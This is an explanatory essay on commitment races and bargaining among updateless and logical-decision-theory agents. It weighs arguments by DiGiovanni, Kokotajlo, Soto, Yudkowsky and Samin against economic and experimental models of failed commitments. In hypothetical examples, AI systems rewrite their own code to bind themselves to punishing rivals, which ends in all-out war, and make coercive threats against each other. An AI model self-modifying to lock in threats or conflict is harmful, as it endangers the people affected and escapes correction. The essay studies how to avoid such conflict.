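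An updateless policy also has to be visible to other agents to bring this kind of benefit, and DiGiovanni doubts that they would readily believe in it. Revising plans in light of new information works well in almost all other decisions, so they have good reason to expect an agent to do so when it bargains.

In his exchange with interstice, DiGiovanni was most concerned with a fair demand that the other party does not observe before she commits. Suppose two parties are dividing ten points. If their demands total ten or less, each gets what it demanded, and otherwise both get nothing. One party is choosing between a fair demand of 5 and a tough demand of 8.

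Suppose the other party sees the demand before she decides, and people like her always accept a fair demand for 5 but accept a tough demand for 8 only half the time. The fair demand is then worth 5 and the tough one 4. Now suppose she has to commit before seeing anything, and the first party thinks there is a 70% chance that she will ask for only 2 and a 30% chance that she will ask for 5. The fair demand is still worth 5, but the tough one is now worth 0.7 × 8 = 5.6.

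An agent may have learned from earlier dealings that committing visibly to fair terms brings better results, but that gives it no reason to make a fair demand here, where nobody will see the demand in time. An LDT agent would also ask for 8 if it had the same estimates and did not believe that the other party's demand depended on its own. Neither agent therefore has an advantage in this example, although Interstice thought that an uncommitted causal decision theorist would lose out to LDT agents here too. Both agents risk getting nothing.

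Interstice also suggested reasons for restraint that don't require the two parties to reason alike. An agent might know from reading the other's source code that the other will refuse a high demand, or it might have evidence that most agents accept only roughly fair terms. DiGiovanni agreed that both possibilities were important, but answered that, by the same reasoning, an agent can commit to a high demand and expect others to notice the commitment and ask for less. Insisting on fair terms with everybody is also risky if some agents may already have committed to high demands.

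### The race to commit first

If a commitment helps only when others see it in time, each party wants to commit first. This creates a commitment race, in which each party gains by binding itself before it learns of, or responds to, the others' commitments. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* describes how this can lead to disaster.

Kokotajlo's argument concerns agents who care only about the expected consequences of their acts, not about how a situation came about. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. Concern for reputation usually restrains them. They would not give in to a threat if doing so would invite more threats later. When the stakes are high enough, though, concern for reputation may not stop them from giving in.

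Who is "first" in such a race depends on what each agent has learned about the others' commitments when it chooses, not on clock time. Suppose Ann binds herself to dare in March, and Ben, who hasn't heard about it, binds himself to dare in May. They crash, and Ann gained nothing by committing two months earlier. Now suppose Ben studies Ann's character in January and works out that she will bind herself in March. If he makes the best of what he knows, he plans to swerve, and Ann wins even though he decided before she committed.

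Thinking about an opponent can therefore harm such an agent, since it may discover a commitment and then give way to it. Kokotajlo compares commitment races to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to let a shared pot grow or end the game by taking the larger part. The players would do better together if both waited, but each gains by stopping just before the other does. Similarly, all the parties in a commitment race would benefit from learning more before anyone commits, yet each has a reason to commit a little sooner. Kokotajlo thinks such agents have strong incentives to become updateless as early as possible, which is like making many commitments at once.

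In his example of a disastrous race, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. They meet many years later and fight an all-out war.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are both standard proposals for dividing a gain. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. Suppose two parties are dividing $100, but the second can use no more than $50. The Nash solution gives each party $50, because that split makes the product largest. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first party $66.67 and the second $33.33, because the first could have hoped for $100, twice as much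 as the second.

If the first party follows Kalai-Smorodinsky and the second follows Nash, they demand $66.67 and $50. Together they want $16.67 more than there is, and each thinks the other is a bully. Each can also cite a respectable principle in its defence. (If each followed the other's principle instead, their demands would leave $16.67 unclaimed.)

One might object that intelligent agents would foresee this and choose better commitments, but Kokotajlo replies that agents face pressure to commit early, before they have had time to become wise about commitments. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He answers that people do fight, especially where there is no government, and that they cannot bind themselves to lifelong revenge just by deciding to, whereas an AI system might by altering its code. He resolved to be updateless himself when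 he first learned of the idea, and is now glad that he had no way to make the resolution binding.

Kokotajlo says he holds these claims weakly and that disastrous commitments need not be the default outcome. The incentive to race to commit also depends on whom an agent expects to meet. If most others refuse to give in to threats, whatever the consequences, committing early to a tough demand mainly leads to fights.

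### Economic models of failed commitments

Economists had studied this kind of failure long before anyone wrote about updateless agents. Schelling argued informally that two bargainers who commit at the same time risk an impasse. Crawford formalized this argument in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982). *Bargaining with uncertain commitment* (Dutta, 2011) explains Crawford's model and reproduces its main result in a simpler setting.

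Two bargainers each demand a share of a pie. If the shares add up to more than the whole, each must decide whether to stick to its demand or back down and accept what the other has offered. Each bargainer learns its own cost of backing down only after making its demand, and neither learns the other's. In Dutta's simple version, the cost is prohibitive with probability q and zero otherwise.

In Dutta's model, each bargainer has probability q of getting stuck with its demand. In one equilibrium, both demand (1 + q)/2 of the pie and back down whenever they can do so without penalty. If q is 0.4, both demand 70%. Both get stuck 16% of the time and lose the pie, so each gets 42% on average instead of half. When q is below one half, every equilibrium involves some risk of disagreement. A bargainer who raises its demand benefits if it alone gets stuck, which has probability q(1 − q), and suffers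 if both get stuck, which has probability q². The first probability is larger whenever q is below one half. Crawford likewise found that bargainers can typically avoid disagreement when commitments are likely to hold, but not when they are sufficiently unlikely to.

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. In their model, a bargainer can attempt a commitment at a small cost c, and the attempt succeeds with probability q. If q is less than 1, repeatedly ruling out strategies that no bargainer has reason to use leaves only one outcome, in which both attempt to commit and end in conflict with probability q².

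A simplified version shows why. Suppose each bargainer can try to commit to claiming the whole pie, and an attempt succeeds with probability q and lowers the bargainer's payoff by c. Someone who has not committed accepts whatever the other leaves, and two uncommitted bargainers split the pie evenly. If the other side tries, waiting is worth (1 − q)/2, because one gets half the pie when that attempt fails, and trying is worth (1 − q²)/2 − c. With q at 0.9 and c at 0.01, waiting is worth 0.05 and trying is worth 0.085. So both try, their demands clash 81% of the time, and each expects less than a tenth of the pie.

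Both agents could commit to claiming half instead, but that arrangement would not last. An agent that expects the other to claim half can get the same half by waiting, without the cost of committing. But if it waits, the other does better by claiming everything.

Ellingsen and Miettinen find three possible outcomes when commitments never fail. In two of them, one side gets the whole pie, and in the third, conflict is highly likely. In the simplified version of this third outcome, each side attempts to commit with probability 1 − 2c, so if c is 0.01, they clash about 96% of the time.

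Dutta objects that, in this model, a bargainer whose attempt at commitment fails has to back down whatever the other does. In reality, a bargainer who could back down at little cost would still prefer to hold firm if it saw that the other was about to give in. Dutta also shows that the risk of conflict can disappear when the cost of backing down may take any value in a range, rather than being either zero or prohibitive. If both sides face the same cost and learn it almost exactly before deciding whether to back down, no equilibrium involves disagreement. A higher demand then leaves the other side less to gain by conceding and makes it more likely to hold firm, which gives each bargainer a reason to ask for less.

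These models therefore disagree about how often commitment leads to conflict, and much depends on whether the parties can still back down after hearing each other's demands. An updateless agent whose policy ignores the other's demand has given up that option. It resembles a bargainer who would always lose too much by backing down. Any two demands that add up to exactly the whole pie then form an equilibrium, so there are many ways to avoid conflict, but the bargainers still have to arrive at the same equilibrium.

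Incompatible commitments do less damage when they are temporary. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen 2014) models bargainers who start with incompatible commitments and reach agreement once one of these lapses, so they lose time rather than the whole surplus. The terms are also more equal when commitments lapse more quickly. An updateless policy does not lapse this way, because the agent keeps judging the policy by the prior it started with.

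Experiments with people give more cause for optimism. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had pairs of people divide €12. A proposer made an offer, and a responder accepted or refused it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could commit beforehand to a minimum share, and a self-interested responder should have insisted on €10. In another, both could commit at the same time, which created the risk of impasse that Schelling described.

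Responders who could commit asked for about half, or slightly more. When both sides could commit, responders kept even closer to half, and the proposers also committed to an even split. By the late rounds, almost no pair in either version lost money through disagreement, although disagreements remained common in the ordinary game without commitments. The participants had practised over several rounds, each time with a new partner, and they evidently shared an idea of what was reasonable. Their success shows that simultaneous commitments need not end badly among people with similar expectations. (The next section considers whether a policy of fair demands could do as much for agents in general.)

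### Learning about the other side without giving way

The drivers in the first example might have avoided the crash if each had let what it learned about the other change its plan. Martín Soto argued in 2024 that agents face a fundamental trade-off, because using information lets an agent choose a better response but can also let others manipulate that response.

The table compares two policies in Chicken against three kinds of opponent.

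| The other driver | See what she does, then make the best reply | Dare regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Swerves whatever happens | 5 | 5 |
| Predicts the agent's policy and takes advantage of it | 1 | 5 |
| Has bound herself to dare | 1 | 0 |

An agent that binds itself to dare, whatever the other driver does, gains 4 points against a predictor but loses 1 point against a driver who has also bound herself. This policy is better if the agent thinks predictors are more than a quarter as common as drivers who have bound themselves. But if two agents both think so, both bind themselves to dare, and each faces the kind of opponent against which the policy loses.

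The same trade-off can apply to facts an agent could work out by thinking. Soto imagines a counterfactual mugging in which Omega consults the trillionth digit of π instead of tossing a coin, and asks for money if the digit is odd. An agent that doesn't know the digit would like to be the kind that pays. If it calculates the digit and acts on the result, it may refuse to pay when the digit is odd and so lose the prize it could have expected beforehand. But knowing the digit might be useful in other ways the agent can't foresee.

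Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that updatelessness does not involve avoiding information. He argued that an updateless agent responds to what it learns as its earlier self would have wanted, so learning something cannot disrupt its plans. In his view, it would have reason to stay ignorant only if another agent punished it specifically for knowing something, and no sensible agent could gain by doing that.

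Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, and said he had described such agents as "scared" of information to illustrate the idea. The agent must decide from its prior whether its later acts should depend on what it learns. If they do, the agent can respond well in some situations but is open to exploitation in others. No rule settles this choice independently of the agent's beliefs, so agents with different priors will adopt different policies, and those policies may clash.

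Yudkowsky's correction is right, but it does not prevent the crash. The two drivers who put s at 0.6 could each see that the other was not going to swerve and still carry on until they collided, because a policy of daring whatever the other did had looked best at the start.

Soto argues that if an agent learned everything first and only then decided which facts to use, an opponent could influence that decision, because it would depend on everything the agent had learned. If the decision did not depend on what the agent had learned, the agent would just be following its prior. One reader proposed a compromise in which agents take account of whatever they calculate but stay updateless about what they observe. Thinking would then never put them at a disadvantage. Soto answered that this would work if everyone did it, but that an agent might still hope to gain by committing before it had thought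 things through.

Another reader asked how updateless agents could race at all. An agent that takes a long time to calculate its decision is only discovering what it was always going to decide, so neither agent decides first. Soto agreed that there is something strange about this, but replied that neither agent knows the result while it is still reasoning. During that time, an agent may believe that the other is running a rough simulation of it and will give way if the simulation dares. That belief can be enough to make the agent stop thinking and commit.

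The same tension between commitment and flexibility occurs in evolutionary models of bargaining. In *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, Ellingsen found that evolution favours a rigid strategy of accepting half or more and refusing anything less when the size of the pie is certain, but that more flexible strategies tend to appear when it is uncertain. Flexibility is more useful when there is more to learn, which fits Soto's view that the best policy depends on the circumstances an agent expects.

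Soto also doubts that greater intelligence would remove the problem. A Go player who improves will find it easier to beat a human, but not a copy of itself. More capable agents would be better at coordinating, but also at getting a larger share. The ability to coordinate might grow faster, but he thinks those who expect superintelligent agents to coordinate easily need an argument that it would.

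### Revising the prior without giving up the policy

An agent that binds itself early may make a bad commitment because it hasn't thought of a possibility that would have changed its mind. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin, 2023) proposes a remedy. Under its definition, an open-minded updateless agent that becomes aware of a new possibility asks what prior it should have had at the start, given that the possibility exists. It then switches to the best policy under that prior, among those consistent with what it has already done. A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its original plan.

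This differs from ordinary updating. An open-minded agent does not change its prior when it learns that a coin landed tails, because it already knew tails was possible. It would change its prior if it discovered that the coin might land on its edge, a possibility it had failed to consider.

Macé and colleagues illustrate the idea with a version of Chicken. A predictor works out Alice's policy and then moves first, and Alice sees the move before making her own. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor swerves if Alice's policy is to dare whatever happens, so she adopts that policy.

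But some predictors are "crazy" and dare regardless of her policy. If Alice assigns this probability c from the start, always daring is worth −10c. Swerving when the predictor dares is worth −1, so swerving is better if c is greater than 1/10. If Alice has never thought of crazy predictors, she expects any predictor to swerve. When this one dares, she realises it might be crazy.

A closed-minded Alice dares anyway and crashes if the predictor is crazy. An open-minded Alice swerves if she decides that she should have given crazy predictors a probability of more than 1/10 at the start. She chooses the policy that would have been best before the game began if she had known about both kinds of predictor. An ordinary updating agent would instead calculate how likely this particular predictor is to be crazy now that it has dared.

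A normal predictor can exploit this. If it foresees that Alice will swerve once she thinks of crazy predictors, it has a reason to dare in order to make her think of them, and Alice then gets −1 instead of 0. She could refuse to revise her policy whenever the revision would make her exploitable, but then she would also crash into any crazy predictor she met. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot always both follow the best policy under its revised prior and avoid this kind of exploitation. They prefer the best policy, even though others can sometimes exploit it.

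*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* gives another example of how strange a fixed prior can seem. Omega tosses a coin and asks for money, and you pay. A week later, it asks again, based on the same toss. Your prior still gives heads and tails an even chance, so if paying was a good policy last week, it looks just as good now. By this reasoning, you would keep paying every week because of a toss you already know you lost.

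Open-mindedness could help one of Kokotajlo's two AI systems if it had committed to the Nash solution without having heard of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. On learning of the latter, the system could ask what it would have committed to had it known that others might favor that solution. DiGiovanni accepts that open-minded updatelessness can prevent clashes that arise only because an agent failed to consider another impartial solution.

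He does not think that this solves the main problem. The two parties dividing $100 may each have studied both solutions. The first still prefers the one that gives it $66.67, and the second prefers the one that gives it $50. If each expects the other to concede, each can commit to its preferred solution. Open-mindedness doesn't prevent this, because each party already knows about the other's solution. The two drivers are in a similar position, since each always knew that the other might dare and gave this a probability of 40%.

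Macé and colleagues also leave open how an agent should choose its prior once it knows all the relevant possibilities. They mention giving every hypothesis the same probability, giving more weight to simple or natural hypotheses, and considering what kinds of evolution might have produced the agents one will meet. If Alice gives every hypothesis the same probability, crazy and normal predictors each get one half, and she swerves. If she uses a method that gives crazy predictors 5%, she dares. Two open-minded agents who know about the same possibilities and reason carefully can therefore still commit to incompatible demands if their priors differ.

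## Whether a policy of fair demands closes the gap

Yudkowsky thinks capable agents would not end up like the two drivers who each hoped the other would swerve. He started working on logical decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who knew each other well would have to defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. He thinks we should be just as suspicious of commitment races, which he expects only among agents who give way to anyone who appears to have committed first. He argues that nobody has a reason to make tough demands of an agent that responds to them in the right way.

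### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

His example is the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who accepts any offer gives the proposer a reason to offer only $1. Refusing everything below $5 removes that incentive, but the responder then gets nothing from a proposer who offers $4, even if the proposer made an honest mistake about what was fair.

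Yudkowsky's policy lies between these two. Suppose the responder thinks $5 is fair and the proposer offers $4, keeping $6. The responder accepts with probability just under 5/6. The proposer then expects just under 5/6 × $6 = $5, less than a fair offer would have brought. In general, if the proposer would keep x dollars, where x > 5, the responder accepts with probability just under 5/x.

| Offer | Proposer keeps | Responder accepts just under | Responder expects just under |
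|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $6 | 83% | $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | 71% | $2.14 |
| $2 | $8 | 62.5% | $1.25 |
| $1 | $9 | 56% | $0.56 |

The responder always accepts $5. In every row of the table, the proposer expects slightly less than $5, and the responder expects more than the $0 that a flat refusal would bring.

Yudkowsky presented the policy in a work of fiction, in which older children teach it to younger ones who are dividing twelve sweets. The responder only makes sure that the proposer doesn't gain by overreaching, and it makes the proposer's expected loss slightly larger as the offer gets worse. It isn't retaliating or trying to destroy everything the proposer hoped for. Other rules give the same incentive but waste more. One reader suggested accepting with a probability equal to the share offered. The proposer again does best to offer half, but the responder then rejects even that fair offer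 half the time.

Mikhail Samin extended the policy to threats and commitments in a 2024 essay on how to give in to threats without encouraging them. The responder looks only at the demand and at what the other side would gain from it, so a proposer that bound itself to $4 last year has no advantage over one that decided on $4 a moment ago. Samin concludes that smart agents will rarely threaten one another or enter commitment races.

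Samin applies the policy to a version of Chicken in which each driver loses 100 points in a crash. If only one driver swerves, that driver loses 1 point and the other gains 5. If both swerve, each gets 0. Flipping a fair coin to decide who swerves gives each an expected 2 points. If the other driver has committed to dare, his driver swerves 97% of the time. The committed driver then expects 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85 points, which is less than the coin flip offers.

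The policy leads to more crashes when the opponent has less to lose from them. In the Chicken game used earlier, a crash pays 0, daring alone pays 5 and the fair outcome is 3 each. To keep a committed opponent from averaging more than 3, a driver can swerve at most 60% of the time, so the two crash in at least 40% of their meetings. If a crash paid the opponent 2 instead, the driver could swerve at most a third of the time, and they would crash in at least two thirds of their meetings.

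### When the parties disagree about what is fair

The parties can follow this policy without agreeing on what is fair. Kokotajlo's two AI systems went to war because they used different bargaining solutions. In the $100 version, the first party thinks it deserves $66.67 and the second thinks it deserves $50. If the first proposes the split it considers fair, the second accepts just under 75% of the time, which keeps the first's expected payoff just below $50. If the second proposes an even split, the first accepts just under two thirds of the time, which keeps the second's expected payoff just below $33.33. Roughly a quarter to a third of their deals fail, which is a real loss but much better than a war.

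The more two parties disagree about what is fair, the more value they lose to failed deals. If each thinks it deserves 60% of a pie, one deal in three fails, and if each thinks it deserves 80%, three in four fail. Yudkowsky's fictional children turn down fewer offers as they come to share an idea of what is fair. A reader of Samin's essay asked whether an agent that revised its idea of fairness after many refusals would become exploitable again. The reader added that if the agent never revised it, negotiations over complicated matters could go almost as badly as if it had refused every unfair offer. Samin answered that children learning together may adjust, but that adults dealing with strangers probably should not, and certainly not towards a lopsided split.

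In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) had earlier proposed a series of offers instead of random refusals. His example is four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 12 points over the four rounds and mutual defection gives each 8. An opponent offers to cooperate in three rounds and defect in one if you cooperate in all four, which would give you 9 points and the opponent 14. He argues that you should refuse, because otherwise everyone who can predict you will offer nothing better.

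Suppose the opponent sincerely thinks that 11 for you and 13 for itself is fair. Accepting those terms would reward people for shifting their idea of fairness in their own favour. Accepting 10 for you and 11 for the opponent would not, because the opponent gets less than the 12 you would have given it. Each player also gets more than the 8 it would get if both defected throughout. Yudkowsky's rule is to accept an unfair bargain only if it leaves both sides worse off than the bargain you consider fair.

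To apply the rule, each side prepares a descending list of payoffs. Yours might start with 100 points for each side, then 98 for you and 99 for the other side, then 96 and 98. Each step is more unfair to you and slightly worse for the other side. The other side does the same from its own starting point.

Suppose the other side starts at 96 for you and 104 for itself, and at each step gives up 2 points while you lose 1. After four steps on both lists, the parties meet at 92 for you and 96 for the other side, losing 12 of the 200 points they could have shared. If the other side had started at 88 for you and 112 for itself, they would have met at 76 and 88 and lost 36 points. The more the other side claims, the less it gets, so it has no reason to exaggerate against an opponent whose list is fixed.

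Stuart Armstrong suggested a less wasteful method in reply. Each party receives what the other considers its fair share, so the first pair of claims gives you 96 and the other side 100. Both do better than under the descending lists. But the other side would get 100 whatever it claimed for itself, so it loses nothing by claiming more at your expense. A commenter pointed out that a player with even a slight preference for seeing others do badly would do so. Yudkowsky's lists include some waste because it is needed to discourage such exaggeration.

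Both versions take fairness as given. Yudkowsky asks readers to suppose a "magical" definition of the fair outcome and then works out how to defend it. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalises the approach by giving each player a "fair set", the outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited. The method does not limit how much two players' sets may differ, and the losses depend on that difference.

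### What the other side has to do

DiGiovanni uses the name "Fair Policy" for the proposal to demand a fair share and reject unfair offers in proportion to their unfairness. He grants, for the sake of argument, that agents who want a symmetrical solution would all choose the same one. Even so, he thinks the policy solves bargaining only if virtually all agents capable of high-stakes bargaining adopt it, or if those who haven't adopted it choose their own policy as the best response to it.

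If agents must commit before they can communicate, the first assumption seems to require that they all reason in the same way and that each takes its own choice to settle what the others choose. DiGiovanni expects capable agents to converge on the best method for many kinds of problem, but not for this one. Nature poses most problems, while other agents pose bargaining problems, so which method is best depends on whom one meets. An agent whose early partners usually gave way has good evidence for asking for 8 points out of 10. One whose partners usually refused has equally good evidence for asking for 5. More intelligence would help each to learn from its own history, and the histories would still differ. He also notes that agents may face high-stakes bargains long before they are as capable as the argument assumes. (He doubts, too, that selection would give them all the same decision theory.)

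The second assumption is easier to test with numbers. Suppose the other party demands either 5 or 8 points out of 10. An agent that accepts everything gets 2 points when the demand is 8, and an agent with the Fair Policy gets about 1.25 on average. If the first agent meets tough demands with probability t and the second with probability u, their average payoffs are

accept everything: 5 − 3t

Fair Policy: 5 − 3.75u.

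The Fair Policy is better if it reduces tough demands by more than a fifth, so that u is less than 0.8t. That is a modest requirement if others can see the policy before they make their demands. If they don't know the policy when they choose, and their choices don't otherwise depend on it, then u equals t and each refusal is a pure loss.

DiGiovanni asks why one should be confident that others will respond to the Fair Policy. To avoid being exploited, an agent that adopts it has deliberately stopped choosing its policy based on theirs. The others can reason the same way. They may expect many agents to comply with an unconditional demand, and so unconditionally demand more than half.

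A reader of Samin's essay made the same point about threats. The target wants a fixed policy of refusing so that threateners leave it alone, and the threatener wants a fixed policy of carrying out threats so that targets give in. Neither has a better claim that the other must take its policy as given. The reader said that the ability of many targets to cooperate against threateners might break the tie, but thought that other factors might favour the threateners.

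The descending offers face a different difficulty. DiGiovanni illustrates it with two AI systems, Friendly, which shares human values, and Clippy, which does not. He accepts that once both have agreed to use the procedure, they will avoid the worst conflict and neither will gain by demanding more. But Clippy may not agree to use it, because it is confident that Friendly would back down without the procedure and it would lose little in a fight. It also suspects that Friendly will become bolder once the procedure has removed the danger of a fight.

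Suppose Clippy demands 8 points out of 10 and thinks Friendly will concede 90% of the time. A fight is worth 1 point to Clippy, so without the procedure it expects 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 1 = 7.3 points. If the procedure replaces the fight with a bargain worth 4 points to Clippy and nothing else changes, Clippy expects 7.6 and should agree to the procedure. But if Friendly, now safe from a fight, concedes only 80% of the time, Clippy expects 7.2 and should opt out. The two then risk a fight that both want to avoid.

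Friendly could promise to demand no more if Clippy takes part than it would have demanded otherwise. DiGiovanni thinks this promise may be unusually hard to verify, because Clippy would have to check what Friendly would have done if it had believed Clippy would opt out. Whether the promise works also depends on what Friendly infers from Clippy's decision to take part.

### How strong a link would be enough

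Adherents of LDT can answer that agents need not see each other's policies if their decisions depend on the same reasoning. In Chicken, a simple condition gives the strength they need. Let r be the probability that the other driver mirrors this one, making whichever choice this one makes. Otherwise the other driver swerves with probability p, regardless of what this one does. Then

daring is worth (1 − r) × 5p

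swerving is worth 3r + (1 − r) × (1 + 2p).

Subtracting one from the other shows that swerving is better when

r/(1 − r) > p − 1/3.

This gives the previous section's thresholds, about 0.21 when p is 0.6 and 0.4 when p is 1. These low thresholds are the best argument for expecting LDT agents to avoid collisions, since a causal decision theorist choosing at the same moment would ignore r.

The threshold for r falls as conflict gets worse. If each driver lost 20 points in a crash, an r of 0.08 would be enough even when p is 1. If a crash were worth 0.9, almost as much as swerving alone, r would have to exceed 0.36 when p is 0.6 and 0.49 when p is 1. Clippy, which doesn't much mind a fight, would need a higher r than Friendly to hold back.

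The threshold also rises if the driver thinks the other driver might be predicting its choice and giving way. Let b be the probability of this, with r still the probability of mirroring and p equal to 0.6 in the remaining cases. Swerving is then better only if r exceeds roughly 0.21 + 0.84b. If b is 0.2, r must exceed about 0.38.

In the previous section's division of ten points, asking for 5, the fair demand, was worth 5 and asking for 8 was worth 5.6. If the other party mirrors the agent with probability r, asking for 8 is worth 5.6 × (1 − r), so asking for 5 is better when r exceeds about 0.11. If the agent were certain that an independent party would ask for 2, asking for 5 would be better only when r exceeded 0.375.

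DiGiovanni doubts that sharing a decision theory provides anything close to the required link. Two agents may treat the same theory as an ideal but model the problem differently, attend to different evidence about each other, or use different shortcuts where exact calculation is impossible. As a rough illustration, suppose the link survives only if they match on all three counts, and each match has an independent probability of 0.6. Then r is about 0.22, which is just enough when p is 0.6 and far too little when p is 1. This may underestimate r, because agents can differ in these details and still reach the same decision for the same underlying reason.

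A history of fair dealing would not be good evidence for a high r. Two agents may each have made fair demands in 95 negotiations out of 100 because each had learned that fair demands get good results. In that case, neither would have chosen differently if the other had. A record of concessions is worse, because it raises p and therefore raises the r that the agent needs.

Better evidence would show what happens to one agent's choice when the reasoning behind the other's changes. If inspection revealed that both agents ran the same program on the same inputs, r would be close to 1. If they shared only part of their code, one could alter that part in trial runs and see whether both demands shifted. One could then alter something private to one agent, and if only that agent's demand changed, that would count against a link. An agent's belief that it resembles the other is weaker evidence. Some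 of the language models Kundu and colleagues tested cooperated in response to similarity scores that were random noise.

Neither DiGiovanni nor interstice gives a value for r. DiGiovanni's demand for decision procedures that are "so strongly logically linked" seems too strict for a single game of Chicken, where a link of 0.21 or 0.4 can be enough. The demand is more reasonable as a reply to the claim that the Fair Policy works for virtually everyone, because that claim requires the link to exceed the threshold in nearly every pair of agents who might meet, including those who care little about conflict.

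### Source code and the expectation of refusal

Interstice's other grounds for moderation, reading the other side's source code and expecting most agents to refuse high demands, need no such link.

Suppose Ann can read Ben's code before she chooses. If the code refuses anything below 5 points out of 10, Ann does best to ask for 5. If the code demands 8 and never settles for less, Ann does best to take 2. They agree in both cases, but Ben's code determines the terms. This supports DiGiovanni's reply that an agent committed to a high demand can use interstice's reasoning equally well. If Ann also had to fix her code before she read Ben's, she would learn his demand too late to respond to it.

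Expecting refusal is a stronger reason to make fair demands. A demand for 8 that others might refuse is worth less than a sure 5 if more than three eighths of them would refuse it, and Interstice's "most agents" exceeds that threshold. There is some reason to expect refusals. DiGiovanni agrees that a wider range of agents will accept fair demands than unfair ones, because fair demands are symmetrical, and that evolution tends to produce creatures that care about symmetrical fairness. The people in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment mostly asked for about half.

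DiGiovanni replies that agents with other origins may not share these preferences. Insisting on fairness with everybody also loses points against some agents. Suppose one agent in ten has irrevocably committed to demanding 8. Someone who always holds out for 5 gets nothing from that agent, while someone who gives in gets 2, so holding out loses an average of 0.2 points per negotiation. That loss is worth accepting if holding out discourages others from making such commitments, though it can't undo those already made.

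Much of the disagreement is about the standard of proof. DiGiovanni was answering the claim that any AI systems able to enter high-stakes bargaining would always avoid catastrophic conflict. Interstice's reasons suggest that such conflicts would be uncommon, which DiGiovanni also believes. Those reasons don't rule out a pair of agents with unusual priors or little fear of fighting.

### Choosing a decision theory as a strategy

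A reader of Martín Soto's 2024 essay on updatelessness argued that choosing a decision theory is a strategic move. Suppose Alice and Bob write programs that play Chicken and can examine each other. If Alice's program swerves whenever it sees that Bob's always dares, Bob's best response is to write a program that always dares and to make this as obvious as possible. Alice should therefore choose a theory that doesn't reward him for doing this.

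The reader's proposed program first tries to agree with Bob's program on a jointly good outcome, such as tossing a coin. If that fails, it caps Bob's expected payoff slightly below what he would have received under Alice's idea of a good outcome, and gets as much for Alice as it can within that cap. With the payoffs used here, it would swerve a little less than 60% of the time against a program that always dares. Bob could then get 3 points by coordinating and slightly less by being stubborn.

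A causal decision theorist could write the same program for ordinary causal reasons, since Bob's program reads it and Bob can adjust. So if others can inspect the fair-demand policy in time, both kinds of agent can adopt it, and it gives LDT no special advantage. If they can't, a causal decision theorist has no reason to carry out the refusals, and an LDT agent has one only if it believes there is a strong enough link between its policy and what others do.

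Soto shared the reader's intuition that always giving the best reply is unwise, but did not think the argument settled what Alice should do. Bob might make a similar move one level up, by writing a program that penalises anyone whose idea of fairness differs too much from his. Alice's best reply to that program would be to adopt his idea. Whether she should try to shape his incentives or respond to the ones he has set depends on which of them she thinks is more likely to adapt.

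Yudkowsky rejects this picture of agents each trying to be one step more sophisticated than the other. He expects sufficiently smart agents to bargain in a way that gives nobody a reason to try this, and to refuse almost every offer from an opponent who tries anyway. The critic replies that this rule is already a standard of fairness for how agents should reason, and that Yudkowsky needs to explain why agents with different starting beliefs would all adopt it.

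Wei Dai was also doubtful. He had thought about commitment races on and off since 2009 without much progress, and said others had got stuck at about the same place. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, but Dai could not see how to generalise that reasoning and build it into a decision theory, even informally. He found it just as plausible that in the eventual solution everyone would try to win the races as cleverly as possible, or that it would be a messy mix of racing and trading.

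Yudkowsky conceded in reply that there was a basic structural problem he did not know how to resolve. He had meant to describe properties that a solution should have, which was enough to rule out some naive proposals, and did not claim to have derived a solution from first principles. The fair-demand policy is therefore a separate proposal about how to bargain, and nobody in the discussion showed that it follows from LDT. An agent could accept LDT and still adopt a different policy because it had a different prior.

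Kokotajlo drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same difficulty. He suspects that no simple algorithm of the familiar kind will handle these situations as well as a wise person with good tools. Real agents also inherit habits and norms that protect them from exploitation, and the more such agents there are, the less a bully gains. DiGiovanni objected that this defence makes threats unprofitable only for threateners who respond to it. The two largely agreed once they distinguished being exploited from being harmed. Someone who never gives in to threats cannot be exploited by them, but may still be harmed when another agent carries one out.

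### Threats made before the facts are known

The dispute resumed in 2026, when DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* recommended changes to bargaining that would leave every party better off whatever its original strategy. He claimed as one advantage that the parties would not have to agree on what was fair. Samin replied that smart agents using LDT would solve the problem without these changes, and pointed to his essay.

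DiGiovanni replied that Samin's argument shows only that it is irrational for Bob to threaten someone he knows follows the fair-demand policy. But Bob may have committed to the threat earlier, when he expected his target to follow some other policy. The threat can then have been worth making ex ante even if it is a mistake ex post.

Suppose Bob can ask for 5 points out of 10, which everyone accepts, or commit to asking for 8. He thinks some agents accept anything and the rest follow a fair-demand policy. The table shows how common he must think the first group is for asking for 8 to be worthwhile.

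| How often fair-demand agents accept a demand for 8 | Share of pushovers that makes it worthwhile | What a fair-demand agent gets when Bob makes it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | more than 6.25% | 1.2 |
| 50% | more than 25% | 1.0 |
| 25% | more than 50% | 0.5 |
| Never | more than 62.5% | 0 |

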